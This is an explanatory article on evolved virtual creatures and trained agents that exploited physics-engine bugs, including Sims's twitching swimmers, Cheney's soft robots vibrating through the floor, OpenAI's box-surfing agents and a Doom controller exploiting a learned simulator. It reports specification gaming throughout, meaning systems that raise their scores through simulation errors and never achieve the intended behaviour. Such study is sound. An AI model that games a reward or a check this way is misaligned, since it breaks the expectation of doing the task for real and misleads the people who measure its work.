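# Evolved virtual creatures that exploited physics-engine bugs for free energy

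## How virtual creatures are evolved, and how the stories were collected

A virtual creature is a simulated body with a controller that moves it. Researchers usually produce both with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and copies them with random changes. Since the 1990s they have used it to evolve creatures that swim, walk or jump in a simulated world. Some of these creatures moved because of errors in the physics engine, the program that computed their motion. Certain bodies and movements triggered the errors, which supplied energy that no simulated muscle had provided.

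The two best-known cases come from Karl Sims and from Nick Cheney and colleagues. Sims evolved creatures made of blocks at the computer company Thinking Machines and published the work in 1994. Cheney's group evolved soft robots in 2013. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) brought both cases to a wider audience in a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers. People discussing AI safety have since used the stories as examples of specification gaming, which means meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

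### The evolutionary loop in Sims's system

Sims's creatures consist of rigid rectangular blocks connected by movable joints. The genetic description of a creature is a directed graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node specifies a block's dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it and how far the joint can bend. Each arrow specifies where a further block attaches, at what angle and at what scale. If an arrow leads back to its own node, the program repeats the block up to a fixed limit, so the description of one segment can produce a whole tail.

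The controller is part of the same graph. Sensors detect joint angles, contacts and, for some tasks, the direction of a light. Simulated neurons combine these signals using functions such as sums, thresholds and oscillating waves, and effectors turn the results into forces or torques at the joints. Because each node contains its own neurons, copying a limb also copies the neurons that control it. Sims capped the strength of each effector in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks it joins, so that creatures could not evolve unlimited strength.

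A run typically starts with 300 random graphs. The program grows each one into a body and gives a score of zero to any creature that has too many parts or whose parts stay lodged in one another. It tests the others in the simulated world for about ten simulated seconds. A fitness function then automatically scores each performance to decide which candidates reproduce. For swimming, Sims switched off gravity, added a drag force on moving surfaces and scored the speed of the centre of mass. He gave more weight to the last part of the test so that a single push at the start would not be enough for a good score. He scored walkers on their horizontal speed over ground with friction. One of the jumping scores was the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached.

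The 60 highest-scoring creatures out of 300 survive. Their offspring fill the other 240 places, and each survivor has offspring in proportion to its score. About 40% of the offspring have one parent, 30% combine stretches of two parents' graphs, and 30% come from grafting part of one parent's graph onto another's. Random mutations alter block sizes, joints and neural connections, and the new population takes the test. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short page accompanying a film of the results, describes this process as a repeated cycle of variation and selection. The runs lasted 50 to 100 generations.

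At those settings, a run of 100 generations involves up to 30,000 tests, or about 83 hours of simulated movement. A parallel computer with 32 processors finished it in around three hours. Sims thought watching and scoring every trial by hand would take too much patience, so he inspected the most successful creatures after each run, when the automatic score had already determined which kinds of movement survived.

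### What a physics engine does in each time step

A physics engine is the program that computes how simulated bodies move, collide and rub against each other. It computes their state at short intervals, called time steps, rather than continuously.

The main parts of a simulation step have changed little since Sims's simulator, which had components for collision detection, contact resolution and time integration. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a new engine for robotics, describes these three, in that order, as the mainstream sequence. *On Solving the Dynamics of Constrained Rigid Multi-Body Systems with Kinematic Loops* (2025) divides the step in nearly the same way and calls the division "ubiquitous across all known physics engines".

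Forces come first. The engine adds up gravity, the torques from the creature's effectors and, in water, the drag. It then has to turn forces into motion, which is the job of numerical integration. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, give a simple version of the rule:

M · v(next) = M · v(now) + (τ − b) · Δt

Here M stands for the masses and inertias of the parts, v for their velocities, τ for the joint forces, b for gravity and the effects of rotation, and Δt for the time step. The engine then moves the parts at the new velocity for the length of the step. The rule treats the forces as constant during Δt, although in a real body they would change as the body moved. The resulting error depends on the method and the step size, and it is larger for fast movements because the forces change more within each step. Sims's published system instead used Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg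 integration, which samples the forces several times within a step and adjusts the step size according to the estimated error. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second.

Contact is harder to simulate. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that most modern robotics simulators step forward in time and then check for collisions, because calculating the exact moment of contact, though possible in principle, is intractable in complex scenes. By the time of the check, a foot may already be inside the floor. Collision detection finds the overlap and measures its depth.

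Collision response is the forces or impulses that the engine applies once it has found two bodies touching or overlapping. Sims used sudden impulses for fast collisions and stiff springs for slow ones, and shortened the preceding time step if a new overlap was too deep. Another common remedy is the Baumgarte correction, which adds a separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap, with a coefficient inversely proportional to the time step. Le Lidec and colleagues present it as a way to stop overlaps from growing over time, since removing them entirely would take too much computation. A real floor returns at most the energy a foot put into compressing it. But a simulated foot can slip into the floor between two checks without meeting any resistance, and the correction will still push it out, which can give the foot energy it never put in.

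Under the Signorini condition, which describes ideal rigid contact without bounce, the contact force can push but never pull, and it must be zero whenever the surfaces are separating. Force multiplied by separating speed is therefore always zero, so the ground's push adds no energy. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that the contact model in MuJoCo and Drake, two widely used robotics simulators, relaxes this condition for sliding contacts, so the normal force (the push at right angles to the surface) can add energy. In the model's equations, the power gained equals the power that friction removes at the same contact, which limits the gain. Smaller time steps also reduce the effect, and Le Lidec and colleagues regard its importance for robotics as unsettled.

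### Free energy and the blindness of the score

In this subject, free energy means mechanical energy that a simulation error creates from nothing. It is unrelated to the thermodynamic quantity of the same name. A simple energy account makes the definition precise. Over one time step, the creature's mechanical energy E should change by

ΔE = W − D + ε

where W is the work that the effectors do, D is the energy that friction, drag and collisions remove, and ε is whatever the computation gets wrong. In an exact simulation ε is zero. When ε is positive, the creature has received free energy.

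The definition excludes some famous tricks. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's first attempts at evolving walkers produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled over and scored well for the speed of their fall. The physics was sound. Their height gave the creatures potential energy at the start of the test, and falling turned it into motion. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle into a stable low position before the test began.

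Nothing in the evolutionary loop computes ε, and the cap on muscle strength limits only W. The fitness function calculates a speed or height from positions over time. Suppose one swimmer paddles at a speed of 1, while another reaches a speed of 3, with two thirds of that speed coming from an integration error. If both survive, the second has about three times as many offspring. Those offspring inherit the shape and timing that trigger the error, and any mutation that enlarges the gain raises the score again. This works only if the error is repeatable, since a random glitch would not pass from parent to offspring. Errors that depend on how a body is built and how it moves are repeatable.

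Experimenters who want to exclude creatures that exploit physics-engine bugs have to add a check from outside the evolutionary loop. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey did this when they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on ordinary PCs with a commercial physics engine, MathEngine. Their populations and run lengths were about the same as Sims's, and their time step was generally 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for a step of that size, and numerical errors built up until their parts flew off in random directions, which the paper describes as exploding. Taylor and Massey aborted a creature's test if it triggered more than a certain number of engine warnings or showed signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable, but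 slower. They concluded that any system of this kind would probably need similar checks, whichever engine it used.

Their checks were aimed at simulations that were falling apart. A creature with a small and steady supply of free energy could pass them.

### The Lehman collection

Most of what the public knows about these exploits comes from the Lehman collection, which appeared online in 2018 and in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists. Elizabeth Ostrowski at Michigan State University had suggested the idea more than a decade earlier. The organisers borrowed the format from Tim Taylor, who had already written one paper by open call and made the successful contributors co-authors.

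The call brought in 90 submissions, from which the organisers selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The journal version has 32 anecdotes, and a preprint version has 27. Everyone who wrote a selected submission became a co-author of the article, and the published version lists 53 authors, including Sims and Cheney.

The organisers sorted the anecdotes into four categories after reading them. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers scores that measured something other than what the experimenter wanted, as with the toppling walkers. "Unintended debugging" covers searches that exploited unknown faults in software or hardware, including the physics-engine cases, although the line between these two categories is open to dispute. "Exceeded experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that nobody had foreseen, such as a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk without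 its feet touching the ground and did so upside down on its elbows. The last category, "convergence with biology", includes other soft robots whose gaits resembled an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop. They came from the same experiments by Cheney that produced a simulator exploit.

Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why researchers had rarely published such stories. First, surprise is subjective, and many scientists consider it out of place in a research article. Second, the surprising behaviour was usually irrelevant to the experiment's purpose or an obstacle to it. Third, articles conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and reviewers often enforce this. Researchers therefore fixed the bug, ran the experiment again and told the story at conferences. Lehman and colleagues worried that stories passed on by word of mouth could become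 inaccurate or be lost.

They also acknowledge that the stories depend heavily on the teller, because surprise, which they define as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, is part of the experimenter's own experience. They warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The exploits may seem obvious to a reader who has just learned how an engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. They ask for some leeway for experimenters who did not have that explanation in advance, and they think experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. This seems fair, and it matters little for the physics exploits, because whether a creature gained energy from an error does not depend on whether anybody expected it.

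The way the collection was compiled is good evidence that the events took place. It is presented as "fact-checked", and people who ran the experiments put their names to the accounts. Sims also mentions a video of "Virtual Creature Bloopers", with outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways of cheating.

The collection is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Only people with a good story had a reason to answer the call. The organisers then chose the best submissions, so the ratio of 32 to 90 reflects their editing rather than the rate of exploits among experiments. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the anecdotes that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, and experienced practitioners seem to agree, but the inference requires a count of uneventful runs, which nobody has made. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners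 as future work, but note that it would also rely on self-reports.

The collection also cannot settle the technical details. It describes Sims's two physics exploits in a single paragraph, 24 years after the original publication, with no code, step sizes or energy measurements. A first-hand witness can reliably remember that a creature shot into the air and that a bug was responsible, but determining which calculation failed, and by how much, would require the program itself. Sims's papers give only a brief summary of the simulator.

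## Sims's swimmers and jumpers: energy from integration errors and faulty collisions

Sims's swimmers gained free energy from errors in numerical integration, the calculation that turns forces into motion, and his jumpers gained it from faults in the code that handled collisions. Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of both cases.

### Swimmers that twitched

Sims scored swimmers on the speed of their centre of mass. He based this on the greatest distance it reached from its starting point, so that swimming in circles would score low.

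According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest form of numerical integration, which holds velocities and forces at their starting values throughout each time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when parts moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

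Sims gave extra weight to the last part of the test, but this could not filter out these swimmers, because a creature could keep gaining energy for as long as it twitched.

### Why fast movement gained the most energy

A weight bouncing on a spring shows how the Euler method creates energy. The example is an illustration and not Sims's code. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting position, v its velocity, h the time step and ω the frequency of the bounce in radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians). The explicit Euler method, which uses only the values from the start of the step, computes

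x(next) = x + h · v

v(next) = v − h · ω² · x

For a weight of unit mass, the energy E is half of v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into that formula gives

E(next) = E · (1 + (ωh)²)

The example has no friction and no outside force, so its energy should stay constant, but it grows at every step. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, and a larger circle means more energy. An Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it always ends slightly outside, where the energy is higher.

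The table shows the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy. The two columns are for the longest and shortest steps that Sims's published simulator typically took.

| Frequency of the bounce | Step of 1/30 s | Step of 1/150 s |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 rad/s | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| ω = 10 rad/s | 24 | 1.9 |

An extra 3% would hardly affect a slow swimmer's score. At ten times the frequency, the gain per step is a hundred times as large, and it compounds over 30 steps into a 24-fold increase. Shorter steps reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

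If nothing took energy out, the faster weight would have about 50 trillion times its original energy after a ten-second test, and a creature with that much energy would fly apart. But a swimmer loses energy to drag. With the longer step, the Euler error adds roughly 3% per second to the slow weight's energy and 330% per second to the fast one's, before compounding. Moderate drag would easily cancel the slow weight's gain but not the fast one's. A successful twitching swimmer therefore had to move fast enough for the error to add energy faster than drag removed it, but not so fast that the simulation broke down.

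The published design of Sims's creatures suggests why small parts were useful. When a joint bent past its limit, a spring force pushed it back, so a part at the end of its range could behave much like the weight in the example. Halving a block's length, width and height cuts its resistance to rotation to 1/32, so the same spring makes it oscillate about 5.7 times as fast. Sims also capped muscle strength, and the most natural reading of his rule is that the cap depended on the larger cross-section of the two joined parts. A tiny flipper on a large block could then have a muscle as strong as the block's cross-section allowed.

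Drag itself could have added energy to a small body part. Sims made the drag on a surface proportional to its area and speed, while a part's mass depends on its volume, so water slows a small part more abruptly than a large one. An Euler step applies the initial drag for the whole step, even as the part slows. If the drag is strong enough, this reverses the part's motion, and in extreme cases the part ends the step moving faster than it began. This is a possible mechanism based on the published rules, and the early simulator may have worked differently.

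### Jumpers that knocked their corners together

Sims scored a jump by either the maximum height of the creature's lowest part or the average height of that part over the whole test. Because both measures used the lowest part, a creature could not score simply by raising one limb.

The bug was in the code for collision detection and response. A creature that brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way triggered an error that threw its whole body upwards. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

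In real physics, a creature cannot lift itself off the ground by striking one part of its body against another, because the two parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel out for the body as a whole. This is why clapping does not lift a person into the air. The error could have produced a jump by applying unequal forces to the two parts, giving the body upward momentum from nothing. Or the forces might have been equal but far too large, so that one part slammed into the ground and the ground's reaction threw the creature upwards. Lehman and colleagues do not say which happened. Either way, the creature ended up with more mechanical energy than its muscles had supplied.

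Such an error is likely at corners. It is obvious which way to separate two blocks that meet face to face, but when only their corners overlap, a program may find several directions that would separate them over almost the same distance. A slight change in position can then change which direction it picks. If it picks badly or overestimates the depth of the overlap, it can push the blocks apart in the wrong direction or with too much force.

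Both scores increased faster than launch speed. A body that leaves the ground at speed v rises to a height of v²/2g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so an error that doubles the launch speed quadruples the greatest height. The average height becomes eight times as large if the creature jumps once and lands before the test ends, because it also stays in the air twice as long. Since Sims allotted offspring in proportion to score, a mutation that made the corners meet slightly more effectively could spread quickly.

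Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched the exploits, many other interesting methods of locomotion evolved that did not violate the laws of physics. The swimmers Sims published in 1994 included creatures with paddles, wagging tails and symmetrical flippers, as well as water snakes that moved in waves. The jumpers were less varied, although several simple ones evolved.

### The simulator Sims described in 1994

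Sims lists two technical papers on the project, both from 1994. The first, for the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, covers the swimmers, walkers and jumpers. The second, for the conference Artificial Life IV, covers creatures that competed for control of a cube. Neither describes the twitching swimmers or the colliding corners.

Sims warned in both papers that any bugs that let energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Round-off errors are tiny inaccuracies that arise because a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, whereas the Euler error would remain even if the computer stored every digit. Langdon's bibliography listing, *Genetic Programming entries for Karl Sims*, includes the warning as one of two quotations from the SIGGRAPH paper.

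Sims added that relying on evolution to find bugs could be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. He probably knew it was amusing because he had watched it happen, so the remark supports the later account, although it does not confirm the details of either exploit.

Lehman and colleagues say that Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, but by the time of the SIGGRAPH paper he was using the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which can be far more accurate. In the spring example, with ω = 10 rad/s and a step of 1/30 s, the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method loses about 0.06% of the energy in a simulated second, while the Euler method multiplies it by 24. Fehlberg's version also shortens the step when the estimated error is too high, so fast twitching would tend to trigger smaller steps, each still with a small error.

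The published collision code had safeguards too. When a new overlap was too deep, the program shortened the time step. This limited the energy it could release as it separated the parts, because a spring compressed half as far stores only a quarter of the energy. Connected parts could overlap near their joint but could not rotate completely through each other. In collision tests between them, Sims used a version of the smaller part cut back halfway from the point of attachment, so that it could swing freely until its far end made contact.

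Sims may have introduced these features to stop the twitching and the corner collisions, but the evidence is indirect. The word "first" in the later account implies that he replaced the Euler method at some point, and the new method addresses the weakness that the swimmers exploited. But no source says that the swimmers prompted the change, and Sims had other good reasons to want a more accurate integrator. The link between the collision bug and the limit on overlaps is weaker still, because Lehman and colleagues say only that the exploits were patched.

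The Artificial Life IV paper repeats most of the simulator description but leaves out the water. Its creatures scored by ending an eight-second contest close to the cube while their opponents were further away. Being thrown into the air would have helped a creature only if it landed in a useful place, so it is not surprising that the paper does not mention jumping exploits.

In the SIGGRAPH paper, Sims also suggested that future experiments could score efficiency, for example by dividing distance travelled by energy consumed. If the program counted only the work done by muscles, this score would make the problem worse, because free energy would increase the distance without adding to the recorded consumption.

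### An earlier report of creatures with paddles

Hayles's *The Power of Simulation* described cheating in Sims's work long before the Lehman collection did, and is a third account of it. Hayles wrote that some creatures had exploited a bug in how the simulated physics defined conservation of momentum. They grew paddle-like appendages and "moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles".

A comment on an online forum quotes the passage and correctly attributes it to N. Katherine Hayles in 1999. Hayles, then a professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the essay in *Critical Inquiry* in autumn 1999 as "Simulated Narratives". She reused it as "Simulating Narratives", a chapter of her 2005 book *My Mother Was a Computer*. The web version that contains the paddle story is undated. It cites a lecture from May 1996 and gives 1998 as the publication year of a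 book by Hayles that came out in 1999, so she probably wrote it between those dates.

Hayles cites no source for the paddles. She then quotes Sims's warning about bugs, with a page reference, so a reader could easily assume that the story came from the same paper, but it did not. According to the endnotes, Sims had given a videotape of the creatures to Nicholas Gessler, who showed it to Hayles and contributed many of the essay's ideas in conversation. Gessler may have passed on something he had heard from Sims. The story could also have come from footage, since Sims's outtakes show unexpected methods of cheating and a 1994 episode of the TV series *Scientific American Frontiers* included extra material from the project.

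Hayles's details about the paddles may not be exact, since there are small errors elsewhere in the essay. In the next example, Hayles says that some competing creatures evolved to be exceptionally tall and won by falling onto the cube. Sims reports that some competitors reached out while falling forward to land on the cube, but he does not say that they were exceptionally tall. Hayles also correctly explains that Sims made taller creatures start further back, but later says that he limited their height.

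The paddle story resembles the case of the jumpers in that creatures strike their own bodies and move in a way real physics would not allow. Hayles's reference to momentum also fits, because unequal forces in a collision between two body parts would violate conservation of momentum. But Hayles describes paddles rather than corners and does not mention jumping.

Paddles suggest swimming, so the story may instead be a garbled version of the twitching swimmers. The swimmers' error could have involved momentum as well as energy. Sims's published simulator tracked a creature through the motion of its joints, and in that kind of simulation the Euler method does not exactly preserve the whole body's momentum. If the early version worked the same way, a fast twitch could have shifted a creature slightly even without pushing against the water. However, this would not explain why Hayles's creatures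 hit themselves.

Hayles was most likely describing the same collision bug as Lehman and colleagues, either in creatures evolved for a different task or with some details changed in the retelling. She may instead have been describing a separate exploit, since Sims ran many evolutions and published none of the failures in detail.

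## Soft robots that vibrated through the floor, and similar exploits in other simulators

Nearly twenty years after Sims, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved creatures made of soft cubes instead of rigid blocks. Some gained free energy by sinking into the floor between two time steps, because the engine then pushed them out with more energy than they had on the way in.

### How small bodies came to have long time steps

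Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, usually built robots from a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of cubic cells and four materials. Two of the materials acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20% in opposite phases. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. A small network of mathematical functions used each cell's coordinates to determine whether it was filled and with which material. The robots had no sensors or neurons, so their gaits depended entirely on where the muscle lay. Each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, and fitness was the distance a robot's centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles.

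The physics engine was VoxCAD, which Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson had written at Cornell University. According to Lehman and colleagues, it saved computing time by estimating how long a time step it could use for each creature. It treated creatures with fewer cells as more stable and used longer steps for them.

Some creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells. With such a long time step, their lowest cells could sink well into the floor before the engine checked for a collision. The engine then applied an upward force to correct the overlap, which threw the body into the air. The body fell and sank in again, and the resulting vibration carried it quickly across the ground.

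Lehman and colleagues do not explain how the upward pushes moved the robots forward. A lopsided body would probably tip slightly with each bounce, and friction could turn that tipping into sideways movement, much as a vibrating phone creeps across a table.

The researchers patched the system by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, so that each rebound lost more energy. They also raised the minimum size of a creature, which ruled out the tiny bodies that had the longest time steps, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce penetration of the ground.

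The published description of VoxCAD does not quite match this account. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, set the step by the stiffest connection in the body and not by the number of cells. They treat each pair of neighbouring cells as two masses on a spring, with a natural frequency ω = √(k/m), where k is the stiffness of the connection and m is the smaller of the two masses. The step must satisfy

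Δt < 1 / (2π · ω(max))

where ω(max) is the highest natural frequency of any connection in the body. Under this rule, a thousand cells of one material get the same step as two.

The two descriptions are compatible if small bodies also tended to be soft. Each extra cell adds another chance of a stiff connection, and a single stiff connection shortens the simulation's time step for the whole creature. If the stiff material were ten times as stiff as the soft one, a creature that lost all its stiff cells would get a time step about three times as long. Alternatively, Cheney's group may have used a version of VoxCAD with a different rule. Their archived source code could settle the question.

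Hiller and Lipson made the floor soft on purpose, because a very stiff one would have required shorter time steps. The floor took on the same stiffness as whichever cell was touching it. They acknowledged that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases" but considered the behaviour realistic enough. Users could also set collision damping anywhere from zero up to the level at which a spring stops bouncing, so adding the extra ground damping may have required only a change of setting.

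### How much energy a late collision adds

An example shows why the length of the step matters so much. Without gravity or damping, a 0.1 kg mass moves down at 1 m/s onto a floor that acts as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 0.1 × 1² = 0.05 J. A real spring would slow it from the moment of contact, stop it at a depth of about 3 mm and return the same 0.05 J.

In the worst case, the mass reaches the surface just as the engine checks for collisions, then travels for a whole step without resistance, to a depth of d = v · Δt. The engine then treats the floor as a spring compressed by d, which stores ½kd² of energy, although no work was done to compress it. The mass still has its original 0.05 J and gains the spring's energy as well.

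| Time step | Undetected depth | Energy added | Energy afterwards | Speed on leaving the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1 cm | 0.5 J | 0.55 J | 3.3 m/s |
| 0.001 s | 1 mm | 0.005 J | 0.055 J | 1.05 m/s |

A time step ten times as long adds a hundred times as much energy, because the depth is proportional to the step and the spring's energy is proportional to the square of the depth. As a fraction of the original energy, the gain is (ωΔt)², where ω is √(k/m). This is the same as the Euler method's error for the bouncing weight in the discussion of Sims's swimmers.

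At the longer time step, damping alone would have to remove 91% of the energy of every rebound to cancel the gain, which would also severely hamper creatures that jumped without exploiting the bug. At the shorter time step, it would have to remove only 9%.

The table assumes no further errors after the engine detects the overlap, but VoxCAD's published update rule would introduce some. At the longer step, it would apply the initial push of 100 N for a full 10 milliseconds, whereas a real spring would weaken as the mass rose and lose contact after about 6 milliseconds. Without damping, the mass would leave the floor at 9 m/s, with 81 times its original energy. At the shorter step, the errors on the way in and on the way out would largely cancel, and the mass would leave at about 1.005 m/s.

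Hiller and Lipson's limit on the time step would have prevented gains of this size. It keeps ωΔt below about 0.16 for the stiffest connection, so if contact with the floor had a similar natural frequency, a late collision could add at most about 2.5%. The 0.01 s step in the example is about twenty times as long as their limit allows. This makes it more likely that the program in Cheney's experiments used a looser rule, as Lehman and colleagues imply.

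### What Cheney and colleagues published in 2013

Neither the 2013 conference paper by Cheney and colleagues nor its 2014 reprint in the newsletter *SIGEVOlution* mentions robots that vibrated through the floor, or any patch to stop them. The account in the Lehman collection came five years after the original paper, but it is first-hand, since all four people who wrote that paper also co-wrote the collection. The collection includes a sequence of frames showing a vibrating robot.

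In one of the 2013 experiments, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for the number of cells they used, which would have encouraged the exploit. A robot that filled 400 of the grid's 1,000 places kept 60% of its distance score, while a robot of ten cells would have kept 99%. But Lehman and colleagues do not say which experiment produced the vibrating robots, and a small body could have been an advantage even without a penalty if it lengthened the time step.

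The 2013 paper also describes a gait called "Jitter" or "Bouncer", in which a robot moved forward by bouncing its rear section up and down. It evolved only in runs with some kind of penalty. These robots probably moved by legitimate means, although the name suggests the floor exploit. They had long bodies, often with a large rear section, rather than just a few cells. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot, so anyone could check this by rerunning the Jitter robots with a shorter time step and seeing whether they still travel as far.

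### Bodies that came apart

The failure was more visible in Taylor and Massey's rebuild of Sims's system, where creatures exploded. The evidence for it is also more direct, because Taylor and Massey described the problem in their own 2001 paper on the experiments.

The explosions were possible because of how their physics engine, MathEngine, held a body together. Sims's simulator described a creature by the positions of its joints, so connected parts could not drift apart. MathEngine treated the parts as separate objects and used a solver to calculate the forces needed to keep the joints closed. If the forces and speeds were too great for the 0.05-second step, the solver failed to reach a solution and the integrator produced incorrect velocities. Taylor and Massey had tried to limit the forces at the joints, but this did not always prevent the problem. They found later versions of MathEngine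 much more stable, although every engine they tried had weaknesses in some situations.

These were numerical failures, and there is no evidence that they raised fitness. Selection for movement favoured vigorous creatures, and the engine could not handle the most vigorous ones. An explosion might have scored well if the false velocities had carried the centre of mass far, but Taylor and Massey do not report this, and their checks were meant to prevent it.

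The tricks that did raise fitness in Taylor and Massey's experiments exploited the scoring. Some swimmers gave one strong push at the start and then coasted to a halt. This beat most of the random creatures in the early generations, and the population often got stuck with this strategy. Giving more weight to the end of the test, as Sims had done, helped only partly. Other creatures started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without sustained swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance travelled by whichever body part had moved least.

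Thomas Ray, who used the same version of MathEngine, deliberately bred creatures that broke the physics. His system had no fitness function, so a person watched the creatures and chose which would reproduce. According to Taylor and Massey, Ray selected some whose parts flew apart and later returned to their proper places, and rejected those the engine could not put back together. The physics error did help these creatures reproduce, because Ray liked how it looked.

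### An overflowing brake, a climbable wall and interlocked legs

The Lehman collection includes two further simulator exploits that did not involve evolved bodies. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a good solution to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They made the braking force so large that the number overflowed, meaning it was too big for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Since zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, the software got a perfect score.

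Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, in which numbers that are too large "roll over" to zero. But under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, an overflow produces infinity. Rolling over is typical of integer arithmetic, so the program may have converted the force to an integer, or the retelling may have simplified the fault. The account is a recollection from about two decades later, although it cites Feldt's earlier published work on the experiment. The error removed a force from the calculation, and nothing in the account suggests it created mechanical energy.

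The other case comes from the development of *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or NERO, a 2005 video game in which robots evolve while the player trains them. The game encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around obstacles. Instead, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them up and over the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, and after the developers dealt with it, the robots walked around the walls. This account is also a later recollection, from a group that includes two of the game's developers, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen. Climbing takes energy, but the account does not make clear whether the bug supplied that energy or only gave the robots a grip they should not have had.

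The evidence for the walker with interlocked legs is a video, *AI Learns to Walk*, which the YouTube channel Code Bullet published in 2019. The walker was simulated in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes how the walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and uses the clip to argue that simulator bugs matter outside simulators. The body probably moved because the engine pushed against the overlapping legs at every step without separating them. The video is good evidence that the walker slid, but it cannot show which calculation was at fault.

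### Box surfing and the missing ramps

OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a controller through trial and error to increase a reward. Two teams played in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls, simulated in the MuJoCo engine. One team earned rewards for hiding and the other for finding the hiders.

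*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the project's research paper, describes how the teams' strategies developed. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were using nearby objects to protect themselves. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb into the hiders' shelters with ramps. Later they used a ramp to get on top of a box and "surfed" it to the shelter. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the project that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 that box surfing surprised the researchers.

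*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation, from a blog post, that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground. Real walkers push backwards on the ground, and the ground pushes them forwards. Someone standing on a box can't drive it across a room this way, because their backward push on the box cancels the box's forward push on them. The hide-and-seek agents could move a box while standing on it because their force did not push back on anything.

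Box surfing therefore differs from the exploits of Sims's and Cheney's creatures. The energy came from the agents' own simulated muscles, so it was not free energy in the sense used here. The way the designers had chosen to make the agents move broke the rule that every force has an equal and opposite one, so more accurate integration would not have helped.

The hiders, however, did exploit faulty contact physics. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. In an earlier version of the game, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. They could do this because the play area had no outer walls, not because the physics was faulty. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area.

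Box surfing is better documented than most of the older exploits because the researchers described it in a paper soon after it happened. The details about the ramps and the endless running come from their blog post.

### Newer simulators and present safeguards

*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the Lehman collection, appeared in August 2026. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both. The sequel contains 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved.

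In 2024, Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to move forward with as many different gaits as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Tests of walking usually end when the robot's torso falls below a certain height, but they removed this limit. The robot managed to move forward with both feet off the ground all the time, which they had assumed was impossible. It fell over immediately and propelled itself along on its hips, with its torso, hands and feet in the air.

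Dharna and colleagues cite both this robot and the hide-and-seek agents as exploiting bugs in a hand-written physics engine. That seems wrong for the robot, because the account describes no incorrect physics. The robot is much closer to the six-legged one that walked on its elbows, which Lehman and colleagues classed as a legitimate solution.

Researchers increasingly train agents inside neural networks that have learned to predict what a game or a physical system will do next, and agents can exploit these simulators too. In an early example from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained such a network on the video game *Doom*, then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, and it could also move in ways that made a forming fireball disappear. Neither was possible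 in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller had reached situations unlike the network's training data, where the predictions were wrong. Such errors may be harder to fix than the ones in VoxCAD, because a learned simulator has no single line of code to correct.

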